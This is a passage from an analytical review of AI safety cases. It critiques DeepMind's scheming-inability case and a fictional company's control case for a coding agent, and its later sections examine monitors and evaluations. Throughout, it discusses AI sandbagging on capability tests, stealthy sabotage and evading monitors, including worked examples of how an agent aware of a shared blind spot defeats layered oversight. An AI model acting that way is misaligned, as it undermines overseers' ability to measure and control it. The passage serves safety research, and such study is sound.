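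Sandbagging is the defeater with the widest effect. DeepMind had listed it among several reasons why poor test results might understate a model's ability (D1.2.1.2-1, and again for the awareness tests as D1.2.2.2-1). The reviewers object that DeepMind then treated the results as reliable, without applying any technique to detect or prevent sandbagging or examining how the conclusion would change if some failures were deliberate. They consider the reasoning circular because a model aware enough to recognise a test of its awareness might have reason to fail it, so DeepMind needs to know that the model lacks awareness before it can trust the test meant to show this.

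There is some evidence that the failures were real. DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, and sometimes struggled with long plans. These failures are more informative than a low score alone because they suggest how the model went wrong. They are not conclusive, since a model might also reason poorly on purpose. The reviewers ask for proof that there was no sandbagging, which no developer can yet supply for a capable model. It would be more realistic to ask for several attempts to draw out hidden ability and an estimate of the remaining doubt.

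### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers assessed how strongly the test results support DeepMind's claims, using the comparison on which confirmation measures are based. They considered whether the tasks represent the capability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results carry over to actual use. They gave their ratings in words because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

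| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that matters in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviour that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment | Weak |

In both branches, the claim about deployment has less support than the claim about the tasks. The side-warrants are missing at this same step, so the flaws in the argument's form and the weakness of its evidence are partly the same problem.

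The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model must conceal what it has done, and in the other, it must avoid an automated monitor. A third test involves breaking rules over a long task, and a model could fail it through poor planning as easily as through a lack of stealth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the remaining two, which involve influencing a person's decision and exploiting a pattern in oversight. The reviewers thought success on these was weak evidence of stealth in particular, because persuasion, speed or weak oversight could also explain it. The good scores therefore count less against DeepMind's claim.

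The reviewers count the 11 awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task unless it modifies a configuration file. One of the other two involves repairing a broken tool, and the other involves finding information in logs. Suppose that the model is initially as likely to lack awareness as to have it, and that each failure is twice as likely if it lacks awareness. Then 11 independent failures would raise the probability that it lacks awareness to 99.95%, but three would raise it only to about 89%.

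Most of the tests also take place within a single session on a Linux computer, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions through stored memory. And a model might understand its situation but fail because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon. DeepMind's best awareness result, 42%, came from a test that required configuration changes, which the model mostly failed to make in other tests. This suggests that the scores partly reflect the difficulty of each task, not only whether the model has the capability.

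The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the ratings were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits.

### Three counter-cases

The team also wrote three counter-cases, which argued that DeepMind had not justified its top claim, whether or not the claim was true. This is a weaker conclusion than counter-cases aim for in Bloomfield and Rushby's version. The team describes its counter-cases as structured defeaters, meaning that each is an argument with its own subclaims that leads to a single objection. The team drew diagrams of two of them but did not publish them.

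The first counter-case challenges the use of test results to show that the model lacks the two capabilities. It contains six arguments, any one of which is meant to be enough:

- Sandbagging may have lowered the scores.
- The awareness tests cover too little.
- The stealth tests provide less evidence than their number suggests.
- Testing a model only from the outside cannot give enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm.
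- The tests record what the model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that does not act on it.
- DeepMind does not argue that behavioural tests are sufficient without other kinds of evidence.

This is itself a disjunctive argument, but that is less of a problem for an objection. The argument about outside testing is the most sweeping. The reviewers cite a failure probability of about one in a billion as typical of what engineers must demonstrate when a system could cause severe harm. Showing this by trials alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind ran fifty trials without a success, which shows only that the model's success rate on that task is probably below 6%. By this standard, no developer could justify a high-stakes deployment with capability tests alone. That may be correct, but the objection is to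 a method used throughout the industry, not to anything particular to DeepMind's case.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight, the support for C1.1.1. DeepMind does not specify what this oversight involves, and the historical examples are evidence against the general reliability of human oversight. AI agents work faster than people and on a larger scale, and many copies may share the same fault. Companies have economic reasons to review less of the agents' work as trust grows. Reviewers get tired, learn to ignore alerts and defer to automated advice. The counter-case also uses DeepMind's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35% to 56% of attempts. The scandal at the bank Société Générale is a closer parallel to scheming than the two software accidents among the historical examples, because a trader there deliberately hid unauthorised positions.

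The third counter-case is that tests of a product cannot justify deployment without assurance about the organisation behind it. A developer may update a model after testing it. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have helped to write it. Managers may relax oversight under commercial pressure, and staff may lack the training or the freedom to raise concerns. This counter-case challenges the use of DeepMind's diagram to make a decision, rather than any particular claim in it, so someone checking the argument claim by claim could easily miss it.

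### DeepMind's position and the limits of the review

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company manages severe risks, is not a response, since it came out ten days before the date on the review, but it changes the status of the two capabilities. The Gemini 2.5 technical report used their combination to define a critical capability level. The 2026 framework uses almost the same definition for a "tracked" level, at which Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. Google requires a safety case only at critical levels, which in this area now concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. Assessments at the tracked level may consider a model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's capabilities, which would allow an openly mixed argument.

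The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, but were unsure whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory six months after the case appeared. If the case was a research exercise, it is unsurprising that it lacks a hazard log or a formal acceptance of risk. The doubts about the need for stealth and the meaning of the tests remain either way. The reviewers called the case unusually explicit for its field, and they could examine it so closely only because DeepMind had published the argument and released its tests.

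The review covers one case, and the reviewers were not neutral about the method. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and one aim of the project was to show how reviewers could apply it successfully. Some of the faults they report, such as the use of a disjunctive argument, depart from guidance that others may not accept.

It is also uncertain how much the method contributed. The team's pooled first notes already contained many of the concerns that the structured review developed, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had found more of them. When the team returned to those notes at the end, it found significant points that the structured work had not developed, such as that DeepMind treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, although a model could have it in part. The first readings were not a clean comparison, because the members had studied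 CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before. No other team reviewed the case without that preparation, so nobody knows how many of the ten new defeaters a careful reader would have found anyway.

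## A control case written out for a company's coding agent

Barrett and Bloomfield tried to reuse DeepMind's case at the fictional Robot-Corp as part of a trial in which a team wrote its own control case. They and four colleagues published the result in August 2026 as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Robot-Corp makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster. For 12 weeks, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the experts who write the safety case and the managers who have to rely on it.

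The trial was meant to test a method for checking understanding. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that hurried work and AI-generated documents can produce a safety case that seems coherent but that nobody involved really understands. His remedy includes a statement in which the decision-maker sets out what they understand, in a form others can challenge. In the trial, team members also listed what they did not understand, which left a record of their doubts about the control case they had built.

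The team gave up on reusing DeepMind's case after finding defeaters it could not resolve. The harm thresholds also differed, since Robot-Corp would tolerate a loss of at most $10 million, a hundredth of what the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. The team then narrowed the proposal from general use of the model to a coding agent for product developers, and wrote a control case in CAE that kept DeepMind's argument as one part. The team has not yet gathered evidence for the new controls.

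### Dividing the permitted risk

The top claim is that the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so the three months make sense only as the period in which the agent works. This outline keeps the team's numbering, in which PC marks the product-code branch and NP the non-product branch:

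- C0: The chance of unacceptable harm is less than 1 in 10,000.
  - C1: With human malice, it is less than 1 in 20,000. (Left to a separate misuse case)
  - C2: Without human malice, it is less than 1 in 20,000.
    - C2.1: From mistakes, it is less than 1 in 40,000. (Left to another separate case)
    - C2.2: From scheming, it is less than 1 in 40,000.
      - PC.C0: Through the robots' product code, it is less than 1 in 40,000.
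        - PC.C1: The agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code by scheming.
        - PC.C2: Physical safety mechanisms on the robot provide a backstop against harm from faulty code.
        - PC.C3: Code oversight stops or detects harmful code before it joins the codebase.
      - NP.C0: Through other routes, the remaining risk is acceptable.
        - NP.C1: The agent's involvement has not compromised the assurance material.
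        - NP.C2: The agent cannot use the company's other systems to cause harm.

The side-warrant for these divisions is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the team can add the branches' chances. A scenario with several causes goes in the branch for its dominant cause. The team has not tested this rule on mixed scenarios, such as a dishonest employee working with a scheming agent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a similar gap in Google DeepMind's safety framework, whose risk categories did not cover misuse combined with misalignment.

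The figures add up correctly down to the claim about scheming, because 1 in 20,000 plus two shares of 1 in 40,000 makes 1 in 10,000. They don't add up below that claim, because the product-code branch uses the whole scheming allowance of 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the non-product branch. The team notes that it has not yet divided the allowance between them. If each branch got half, the product-code claim would have to fall to 1 in 80,000. If both branches got 1 in 40,000, the total would rise to 1 in 8,000, and the top claim would be false even if every branch met its target.

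Three quarters of the permitted risk also lies outside the case, under the claims about malice and mistakes. The team left both claims to separate cases that it did not write. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat a claim that relies on a separate case as unsupported until that case delivers a result. By that rule, Robot-Corp's top claim would remain unsupported even with perfect evidence about scheming.

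Nobody derived the starting figure either. The team member who studied the deployment decision wrote that they did not understand at all where 1 in 10,000 came from, and that the decision depended on it. The team rated this problem only moderate in its list of defeaters, which seems low given that all the other figures follow from this one.

### Three legs under the product-code claim

Three arguments, which the team calls legs, support the product-code claim. The inability leg adapts DeepMind's argument about stealth and situational awareness. The physical leg relies on limits that software cannot override, keeping the agent away from safety-critical settings, and safety monitoring that works independently of the robot's software. The oversight leg relies on checking the agent's code before developers merge it into the product's codebase.

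The side-warrant is that the three legs together build enough confidence for the figure of 1 in 40,000. It does not explain how they produce that figure, and the team acknowledges that this needs more work. Bloomfield and colleagues advise treating alternative arguments as if all were needed, because otherwise an author could develop one and neglect the rest. Under that rule, the open defeaters against the inability leg leave the whole product-code claim unsupported, even if the other two legs are strong. The team expects to remove the inability leg from the next version.

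The oversight leg is the most developed of the three. It has five controls, described here in outline:

- Every change must trace back to an approved request.
- Several automated tools that work in different ways check each change, on systems that the agent cannot alter.
- A further analysis examines the agent's contributions together as well as singly.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, and the engineer who instructed the agent does not act as reviewer.
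- If anyone confirms scheming, the company suspends the agent and withdraws its recent work.

According to the side-warrant for this leg, PC.SW3, the oversight is effective if it has four properties: coverage, independence, composition and response. No two properties may fail for the same reason. The team does not state which of the five controls establishes which property. Two of the controls, the varied tools and the separate reviewers, appear to belong under independence. To check that the list is complete, readers have to match the controls to the properties themselves.

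A concretion step defines the adversary and the measure of success. The case assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as Robot-Corp's best reviewer and has read the entire codebase and review process, but cannot alter the checking systems or the record that links changes to requests. The measure of success, E, is the proportion of deliberately planted harmful changes that the controls stop or detect before merging, with a false-alarm rate that developers can tolerate. This is clearly better than claiming that oversight is "effective", because the company could run a trial to test it.

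But "at least as well" sets a minimum for the adversary's skill and no maximum, while any real trial uses planted changes of a particular quality. If Robot-Corp's own staff write those changes, the changes can hardly show more skill than its best reviewer has, so the trial would cover only the least skilled adversary that the claim includes.

E also has no value yet. The team writes that it follows from a bound in the side-warrant for the three legs, but that side-warrant contains no bound. One might be calculated as follows. Suppose the agent is certain to write one harmful change in the three months. If the oversight leg misses 1 in 200 such changes, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200 of those it misses, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000. If the agent made ten attempts, the chance of harm would be about ten times the allowance.

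A trial could test targets of this size. A run of about 600 planted changes without a miss would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 200. Testing the physical limits would take a similar run, using faults like those that get past review, since the limits would face only those faults in use. Showing the combined figure directly would take about 120,000 three-month periods without harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, without other information, a failure-free period of operation gives only about even odds of another of the same length. Dividing the claim into layers therefore makes it more practical to test, provided someone measures each layer.

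The team lists a test for each control in the oversight leg. For example, Robot-Corp would measure whether its tools tend to miss the same faults, and would compare reviewers who saw the agent's explanation of a change with reviewers who did not. It would also trigger a real alarm and record how long the suspension takes and whether the withdrawal covers everything it should. The physical leg has no such list, and consists of three claims without planned evidence, side-warrants or defeaters.

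### Withdrawing the inherited premise

DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that oversight works as well on AI as on people, and Robot-Corp's case reused it as the warrant for one of its substitutions. Reviewers had already called the comparison weak, but the team withdrew the premise for a different reason. It contained no quantity and no measurement could bear on it. The team concluded that a premise nobody could show to be wrong did not protect the case.

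The replacement premise is that the controls stop or detect at least a proportion E of harmful changes. It does not require any reviewer to outwit the agent. The controls apply to every change rather than a sample, the agent cannot reach the checking systems, and the tools are supposed to have different blind spots. Robot-Corp could never have found the old premise false. It could find the new one false if its oversight falls short of E, but only once someone sets a value for E.

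The withdrawn warrant remains in the claim tree, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what changed and why. But the substitution that depended on it also remains in the inability leg and now has no justification, which is another reason to remove the leg.

### Eighteen defeaters

The team collected defeaters from four sources: its attempt to check the logic, the doubts it had inherited about DeepMind's case, a group brainstorm, and drafting the case itself. It listed 18 of them in a table with the category, target, status and severity of each.

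| Category | High | Moderate | Other rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 1 | 1 (low) | 4 |
| Inability | 3 | 7 | 1 ("structural") | 11 |
| Structure of the case | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The team has not refuted any of the 18 defeaters or accepted any as a residual doubt. One is superseded because it challenged the withdrawn premise. Another has the status "addressed, unresolved", which is contradictory in Assurance 2.0, where "addressed" means that the team has changed the case so that the defeater no longer applies. The other 16 are open or unresolved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats a case as incomplete until every defeater has been dismissed or accepted as residual, so Robot-Corp's case is far from complete.

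Most of the listed defeaters concern the part of the case that matters least. Eleven of the 18 are about inability, and two of the control defeaters also target claims in the inability leg. Deleting that leg would shorten the table to five entries without making the agent any safer. One of the two control defeaters it would remove, which the team rates high, is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, however little stealth it has. Robot-Corp needs to keep this defeater, so someone has to move it from the stealth claim it targets to the oversight leg before the inability leg is deleted.

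It is clearer where the other two control defeaters belong in the case. One, rated high, is that the four properties of oversight may share a cause of failure. The other, rated moderate, is that there is no established practice for analysing an agent's contributions together, so Robot-Corp would have to work out its own standard for how well this control should perform.

The table is also incomplete. Nine defeaters in the written claim tree outside the inability leg have no row of their own, including the doubt about mixed scenarios and the doubt that the automated tools may miss the same things. Nor does at least one within the inability leg, about selection bias among the experts it relies on. One of the table's highly rated defeaters, about long use of the agent changing employees' behaviour, challenges a side-claim that all residual risks are known, but the written tree contains no such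 side-claim. The two lists probably come from different versions of a case that was changing quickly, but a manager who relied on either would be misled about what was in doubt.

The severity ratings are hard to compare because they refer to different things. One doubt about test results is rated high for the inability leg and irrelevant to the control legs, while another is rated low "at the case level". *Defeater Cards* recommends rating how badly a defeater damages the argument separately from how likely it is and what would follow. A card would also record who raised the doubt, what would prompt another look, and what risk remains after any remedy. Robot-Corp's table has no columns for these. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "defeater hacking", which means choosing or classifying defeaters to make a case look robust. Nothing suggests that the team did this, but a long list of defeaters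 for one leg and an empty list for another could still make the case look more robust than it is.

### Answering a doubt or moving it

The team wrote separately about ten defeaters that bear on oversight, several of which came from the review of DeepMind's case. The team dealt with them in five ways.

| Disposition | Defeaters | What became of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Four, on reviewers being no match for the agent | It now depends on the unmeasured rate E |
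| Deferred | Three, on timing | Design changes answer part of it |
| Deliberately untreated | One, on sandbagging | It belongs to the leg that the team expects to delete |
| Partly cancelled | One, on approved requests being wrong | It passes to the requirements process and the physical limits |
| Discharged by composition | One, on missed faults causing physical harm | It passes to the physical limits |

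Assurance 2.0 allows authors to cancel a defeater by changing the claim. The four cancelled defeaters all attacked the assumption that human reviewers can outdo the agent, and the case no longer assumes this. But Robot-Corp still needs to catch harmful code, and reviewers might still fail for the same reasons. The team itself plans to measure whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they work through more changes, and it notes again elsewhere in the tree that the agent's descriptions of its work could influence them. Cancelling the defeaters replaced four objections with one question, which a trial could settle as long as the planted changes reflect all four objections.

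The treatment of sandbagging is less convincing. The team argues that it does not matter if the agent hid its abilities in an earlier test, because the controls examine the code the agent actually writes. This is true of the controls themselves, but someone still has to decide how skilled an adversary Robot-Corp should use when it sets E. The team recommends that AI developers publish capability test results so that customers can calibrate that skill level. If a model underperformed on those tests, Robot-Corp would prepare for too weak an adversary.

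Passing a doubt to another layer answers it only if that layer has a supported claim that covers it. For example, reviewers may overlook a fault, and the team passes that doubt to the automated tools. But the tools have their own defeater, which is that they may all miss the same things and so catch no more than one of them would. Whatever they miss is left to the physical limits on the robot, but that leg has no planned evidence and no recorded doubts, so the original doubt is still unanswered.

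The physical limits also cannot contain every kind of unacceptable harm. They may keep a robot from moving too fast or pressing too hard, but faulty software could cost customers more than $10 million without injuring anybody. The oversight leg has no backup against such losses, so E would have to meet the product-code target alone. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the permitted miss rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000.

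Harm from a mistaken request raises a similar problem. The traceability control can confirm that someone approved the work, but not that the request was right. The team leaves this to the company's requirements process, but the case contains no claim about that process. Robot-Corp's earlier safety case for code written by people may cover the process, but the new case does not cite the earlier one for this purpose.

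### Three defeaters about time

The three deferred defeaters challenge the claim that Robot-Corp can suspend the agent and withdraw its work once it has confirmed scheming.

One possible defeater is that harm may occur between detection and response. The team answers that the main checks take place before merging, so slow human reactions do not matter for anything caught there. This covers most of the agent's work, but some detections will come later, from the analysis of past contributions or from periodic checks on the agent's behaviour. Robot-Corp would then trace everything the agent had contributed since the last version known to be sound, and hold it until someone had rechecked it. The code would already have been in use for a while, so the team records this gap as a defeater.

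A separate hazard analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), supports the concern. It applies three established safety engineering methods to a coding agent at a generic AI company and finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective. Robot-Corp's suspension drill should therefore have a time limit based on how quickly harm could occur, but the team plans only to record the time taken.

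Another defeater is that the agent may become more capable during the three months. The team therefore ties the claim to a fixed model version, supporting software, and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code, but none of its code may be merged until Robot-Corp has repeated the evaluation. The team compares this with ISO 26262 and UL 4600, safety standards for road vehicles and autonomous products, which impose a similar duty when a system changes.

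The configuration condition replaces a vague worry about progress with an event the company can detect. It works less well for changes that don't alter the configuration. One team member pointed out that an agent could become more effective by accumulating context and learning the codebase and its reviewers, without any update that would prompt a new evaluation. The condition also covers only the agent, although E depends just as much on the checking tools and the people. The hazard analysis found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent. If Robot-Corp replaced half its reviewers or doubled their workload, the condition would not require it to measure E again.

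The last of the three concerns code in robots that customers have already bought. Suspending the agent does nothing about this code, and the case counts harm over the life of the product. The team concedes that the suspension claim is insufficient here. It relies on the checks before merging and the physical limits to reduce the danger. If scheming were confirmed, it would also audit every shipped version containing the agent's work and recall products if necessary. It leaves the remaining risk to a residual-risk analysis, but the case is still too immature for one. The team member who studied the system was unsure whether audits and recalls would work at scale. They thought this uncertainty was acceptable for a decision about further investment but not for a decision to deploy.

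### Assurance material that the agent helped to write

An agent that writes code also writes tests, comments and descriptions of its changes, and Robot-Corp might use some of these as evidence that the code is safe. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes the general problem that traditional assurance cases assume the system and the evidence are fairly stable and people manage changes, whereas AI agents can alter the system, select or produce the evidence, and work faster than anyone can update the case.

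The Robot-Corp team gave this problem its own branch, under NP.C1, with a claim for each kind of access the agent might have:

- Material that the agent produces while coding counts as evidence only where an independent check confirms it. Robot-Corp would keep a register of such material, with the relevant check beside each item.
- The agent has not written or modified the tools that produce assurance evidence. If it did help with a tool, that tool does not count towards the required variety.
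- The safety case, the review process and the decision process lie outside the agent's permissions, and the company enforces and monitors this exclusion.

These claims are among the more original parts of the case, and an ordinary safety case would have little reason to include them. They are not yet firmly established, because tests written by the agent still appear in the evidence for code oversight. The ban on using the agent for safety work is also only a rule for staff so far, so a breach might go unnoticed.

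The branch is also awkwardly placed, because it sits on the non-product side of the tree, with the company's finance systems and contracts, but matters most to the product-code side. If the agent had helped to build the checking tools, they might share its blind spots and so lack the independence that PC.SW3 requires. The team recognises this connection in one of its defeaters, but the tree does not reflect it, because the side-warrant for the whole structure assigns each harmful scenario to a single branch and then adds the chances. Compromised evidence makes the figures in other branches unreliable, so it can't be treated as a separate way of causing harm with its own share of the allowance. A side-warrant on each evidence step, stating that the agent had no uncontrolled part in producing the evidence, would put the condition where it applies.

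### From deployment to further investment

The team could not make a case for deploying the agent because Robot-Corp had neither built nor tested the controls. It therefore changed the decision that the case was meant to support. The head of product development would now decide, at a project review, whether to keep paying for the controls and the evidence needed for a later deployment decision. The company could reverse this decision if the work went badly. The team regards the change as a success for its method, because finding serious doubts early led it to alter the system and the decision instead of refining an argument that would fail.

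A manager could reasonably use an incomplete case this way, since its open claims show what the money would have to pay for. However, the team did not change the top claim to fit the decision. The claim still concerns the chance of harm from an agent in use, while the manager needs to know whether the controls are likely to work and are worth their cost. The team acknowledges this inconsistency. It did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, or estimate the cost of false alarms. The team member who examined the decision recorded having no understanding of what declining or delaying deployment would cost, although the decision depended on it.

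Another member worried that Robot-Corp might face an endless series of such reviews. If sandbagging or a failure of imagination makes every evaluation inadequate, the company will eventually have to decide while still uncertain. Each extra round of work the company funds postpones that decision and makes it harder for a manager to abandon the project.

The trial cannot show that the controls would work, because none of the evidence for them has been gathered yet. It also cannot show that the argument is valid. The team checked whether the top claim would follow if every assumption held and every defeater were resolved, but only for an earlier version of the case, not the published one. The same people invented the company, designed its controls and judged the result, with support from the researcher who had devised the method. They wrote tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case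 but did not run them. One member distrusted how complete the oversight argument looked, and remarked that a good argument can make people feel they understand before they actually do.

The trial does provide some evidence about where doubts come from. The CAE structure helped the team examine four simplifications inherited from DeepMind, such as treating human and AI stealth as equivalent. The team found none of them accurate enough to rely on, and three became defeaters. It found other problems only when it compared its case with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer. The case left out the possibility that an AI might influence staff or make a malicious employee more capable, and nothing in the diagram had led the team to consider it.

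## Whether the notations suit an opponent that adapts and grows more capable

The Robot-Corp team overlooked the risk that an agent might influence staff, but that omission alone does not show whether the diagram or the people drawing it were at fault. A notation is at fault if it has no place for the missing information, but if authors leave an existing place empty or fill it badly, the fault lies in how they used it. Judging the notations fairly means asking separately whether they can express a control argument, whether the usual evidence works when the system may choose how to behave, and whether a finished case stays true as the model changes.

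### What a diagram can express about an opponent

Authors can put any true-or-false statement in a GSN goal or a CAE claim, so they can write about a scheming agent as easily as about a worn bearing. But a control claim concerns the worst case, because it has to hold for whatever the agent chooses to do, whereas a claim about accidents usually concerns an average over the conditions that a system will meet.

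Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful changes to motor code, 1% of those to sensor code and 10% of those to configuration files. If harmful changes are equally common in all three places, the monitor misses 4% overall. An agent that knows where the monitor is weak can raise the miss rate to 10% by making harmful changes only to configuration files. An author could write either figure in the same box of the argument diagram. A CAE concretion step would make the author justify the choice, but a careless author could still defend the average.

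Both notations are weaker at showing what separate branches have in common. Their lines connect claims to their support, so no line shows a single cause that could undermine two branches. CAE requires a side-warrant to claim independence where a step needs it. GSN has no such rule, so when the claim is missing, the omission is partly due to the notation.

Both notations also lack a basic element for recording when a claim expires. An author can name a model version in a GSN context element, but the diagram does not change when the company replaces that version.

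### Safety cases and security cases

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines safety by the harm a system may do to its environment and security by the harm the environment may do to the system. By these definitions, controlling a scheming agent is a safety problem, because the agent is part of the system and the harm falls on people outside it. But the agent chooses its actions as an attacker would, so the company also needs security methods.

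Engineers have mostly kept safety and security apart, particularly in defence. Feakins and colleagues point this out when they object to the phrase "national security safety case", which one AI policy paper uses. They cite *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (2017), in which Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly describe significant differences between the fields and practical difficulties in moving from one kind of case to the other. Security-informed safety instead keeps the structured safety case and examines how an attack would affect it. This changes what the author has to argue more than it changes the notation. For example, a claim that no single sensor fault can disable a brake may be true of random faults but irrelevant when an attacker can falsify every sensor at once.

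The main difference is in the evidence. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, observes that safety assurance has concentrated on random hardware faults, design faults and operator error. When an unusual combination of inputs triggers a failure, analysts may treat the inputs as independent or random, and Thomas argues that this assumption does not hold under a credible threat of attack. Suppose a failure needs three conditions, each present in one hour out of 100. If they are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a million, but someone who can bring about all three can cause the failure at will. The failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore applies only if nobody is trying to cause the failure, which a control argument cannot assume.

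Security and nuclear engineering offer a way to bound the problem. Nuclear engineers set a design basis, the worst set of conditions a plant must withstand, and the financial sector similarly uses "design basis threats". In a control case, the design basis would be the most capable agent the argument is meant to hold against. Robot-Corp's case set a minimum skill level for its adversary, but a design basis needs a maximum. Without one, nobody can tell when a better model is too capable for the case to cover.

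Bloomfield and Rushby also describe protection systems that keep a plant within limits on pressure, temperature and flow without needing detailed measurements of the core. Control measures follow the same principle when they restrict an agent's actions without relying on knowledge of its aims. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of diverse safeguards or defence in depth in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on red teaming and on adjusting the model, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Control cases address this criticism by putting the safeguards outside the model, but only if the safeguards do not fail together.

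### Layers that share a blind spot

Suppose a company checks its agent's code with a monitor and then with human reviewers, and each check misses 1 in 200 harmful changes. Assuming the misses are independent, the company claims that 1 harmful change in 40,000 gets past both. But suppose 1 harmful change in 1,000 is of a kind that neither check can detect, perhaps because the monitor's designers learned what to look for from the same reviewers. Then at least 1 in 1,000 gets past both, 40 times the rate the company claimed.

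Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because the blind spot accounts for only a fifth of each layer's misses and both layers would still show a miss rate of 1 in 200. The company could send the same planted changes through both layers. But a run of 600, which is about enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 200, would have a 55% chance of containing no example of the blind spot. The company would need about 3,000 changes for a 95% chance of including one. That figure assumes that at least 1 in 1,000 planted changes falls in the blind spot, but staff who share the blind spot might never plant such a change.

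An agent that knows about the blind spot makes its rarity irrelevant.

| Situation | Chance that a harmful change gets past both layers |
|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 1 in 40,000 |
| They share a blind spot, which the agent hits only by chance | About 1 in 1,000 |
| There is a 10% chance that the agent knows the blind spot and uses it | About 1 in 10 |
| The agent certainly knows the blind spot and uses it | Certain |

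A safety engineer working on accidents could stop at the second row, but someone writing a control case has to defend a position between the second row and the last. Which position is right depends on what the agent could learn about its overseers. Either notation can record doubt about this against the step that combines the layers, but the estimate of what the agent knows has to come from outside the notation.

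### Tests that a model can choose to fail

DeepMind's reviewers recorded sandbagging as a defeater, and extra testing may not remove it. In the earlier example, a failed sabotage test favoured inability by a likelihood ratio of 19 if an able agent would do its best, but by only about 1.8 if there was an even chance that it would fail on purpose. If an able agent would deliberately fail nine times out of ten, the ratio falls to 1.05. A company that was 50% confident that the agent was unable before the test would then be only 51% confident after it.

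Adding tests helps little if the agent decides once to hide its ability and does so on every test. Let q be the probability that an able agent has decided to do this. An able agent then fails every test with probability at least q, and an unable agent does so with probability at most 1. However many tests the agent fails, the likelihood ratio in favor of inability therefore cannot exceed 1/q. If q is one half, the limit is 2, and failed tests can raise the probability that the agent is unable from 50% to at most 67%. Raising it from 50% to 95% takes a ratio of 19, so the company would first have to show, using evidence other than the failed tests, that q is no more than about 5%.

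A pass is still evidence of ability. If q is one half, an able agent passes a single test with probability 0.475 and an unable one with probability 0.05, so one pass favours ability by 9.5 to 1. Capability tests can therefore still reveal a dangerous ability in a model that might sandbag, but they are much worse at ruling one out, which is what an inability case needs them to do.

Much depends on whether the model can tell a test from real work. If it cannot, it would have to underperform in both to hide its ability, and would do little harm while it did so. DeepMind's awareness tests are only indirect evidence on this question, because they did not measure whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell an evaluation from an ordinary assignment.

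The same uncertainty affects evidence that a model has become safer. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, on training models to reason about written safety rules before they act. They describe it as an implicit argument that this training reduces the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. A fall in measured scheming would support that decision if the models behave the same way in use, but training could also produce the fall by making models better at recognising the tests. In CAE, the author would have to rule this out in the side-warrant for substituting test behaviour for behaviour in use. The notation has a suitable place for the statement, but the author lacks a reliable way to support it.

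A control case depends less on the agent's honesty because a red team can supply the harmful changes. However, if the agent sandbags, the company may still misjudge how skilled the red team must be.

### Keeping a case true as the model changes

Complaints that safety cases go out of date predate frontier AI. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the engineer Ewen Denney acknowledged a perception that people get a case approved and then forget about it. He thought it should be an active document that engineers update as they learn more about hazards and safeguards. Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli had already set out this idea, with an aviation example, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai proposed connecting measurements of a system's safety to the core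 parts of its case, mainly through the risk model behind the system's safety architecture.

Cârlan and colleagues brought the approach to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the management system they propose links claims to the state of the AI system and to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Software partly automates revisions to the case. They demonstrated the system on a cyber risk template.

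*A Structured Approach* adds a reusable argument for updates. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports this by showing that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that the indicators stay within limits set in advance. Records show who approved the revised case.

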